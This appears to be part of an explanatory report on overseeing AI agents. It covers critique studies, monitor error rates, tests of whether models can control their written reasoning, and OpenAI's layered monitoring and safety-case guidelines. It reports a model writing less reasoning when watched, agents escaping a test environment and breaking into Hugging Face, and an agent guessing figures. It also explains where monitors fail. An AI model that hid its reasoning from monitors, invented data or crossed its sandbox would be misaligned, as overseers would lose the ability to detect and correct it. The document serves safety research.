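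| Giving the second person a model's critique | 24% received a poor rating | Only answers that the critic had criticised |
| Listing requirements and assumptions | 65% of wrong answers recognised, against 39% with a flowchart | A follow-up found little gain in accuracy |

Only the first result measures the effect of training an agent on the improved data. McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal experiment would compare models trained with and without the critic's help, but that it was too expensive.

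People and models also catch different errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) examined three experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents, partly because the agents found many errors themselves, often through code and logs. The person also checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. Similarly, a program could compare the totals on expense claims while the trainer asks why someone needed two hotel rooms on one night.

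### Monitors of actions and reasoning

A monitor is an automatic system that reads an agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and flags anything suspicious. In *Beyond Final Answers*, a model judge flagged 92.2% of the runs in which human reviewers saw a hallucination. About a fifth of its alarms were false, and its judgments about logic errors agreed only slightly with people's.

False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 demonstrations, 120 of which cheat. It catches 92% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest demonstrations. Reviewers then get about 604 flagged demonstrations, of which only about 110 are cheats. That is still far better than checking 604 at random, which would find about seven cheats.

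A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch mistakes that the agent's actions don't reveal. When the agent types 180.00, the action looks the same whether the agent read the amount in a document or made it up. But if the agent has written that it can't open the bill and will guess, the monitor can catch the guess. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

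In March 2026, this approach looked fairly secure. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which models were asked to change their reasoning, for example by avoiding a particular word. Most of the 13 or so models succeeded in less than 10% of cases. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. A model that can't control its reasoning when asked will probably also find it hard to hide a plan in it.

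By September, the results were much worse. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives these success rates for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Followed instructions to change its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The March figure isn't directly comparable because models control longer reasoning less well. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when it knew a monitor would read the reasoning. The test measures what a model can do when asked, so a high score doesn't mean Astra normally hides its intentions. OpenAI reports that Astra caused about half as many serious alarms as GPT-5.6 Sol in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. The drop may well reflect better behaviour, but if the alarms relied partly on written reasoning, some of it could have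 occurred because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on reasoning alone. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system with several layers. Classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads the conversation and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs the events behind anything the reviewing model flags. To check the classifiers, the system also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Training runs for the most advanced models skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewing model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that the system needs extra computing equal to 20% of the computing that the company monitors.

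The system has caught at least one real incident, in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. OpenAI also tested the new system on the records of the Hugging Face attack, and it raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This test is weaker evidence because the designers already knew about the attack. Both results come from OpenAI and concern agents that crossed a clear security boundary, which an expense agent that invents $180.00 does not do.

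On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main recommendations. Developers should clean their training data using both agents and human reviewers, penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and keep records that nobody can alter. A monitor should be able to pause a run automatically and alert a person on call.

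The guidelines also recommend hiding the model's reasoning from automatic graders. If a grader lowers the score whenever the expense agent writes that it will guess an amount, the agent may learn to guess without mentioning it. A monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its findings don't become part of the reward.

OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, it wrote that it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during training. It now considers training its most advanced models responsible only if they have no live internet access.
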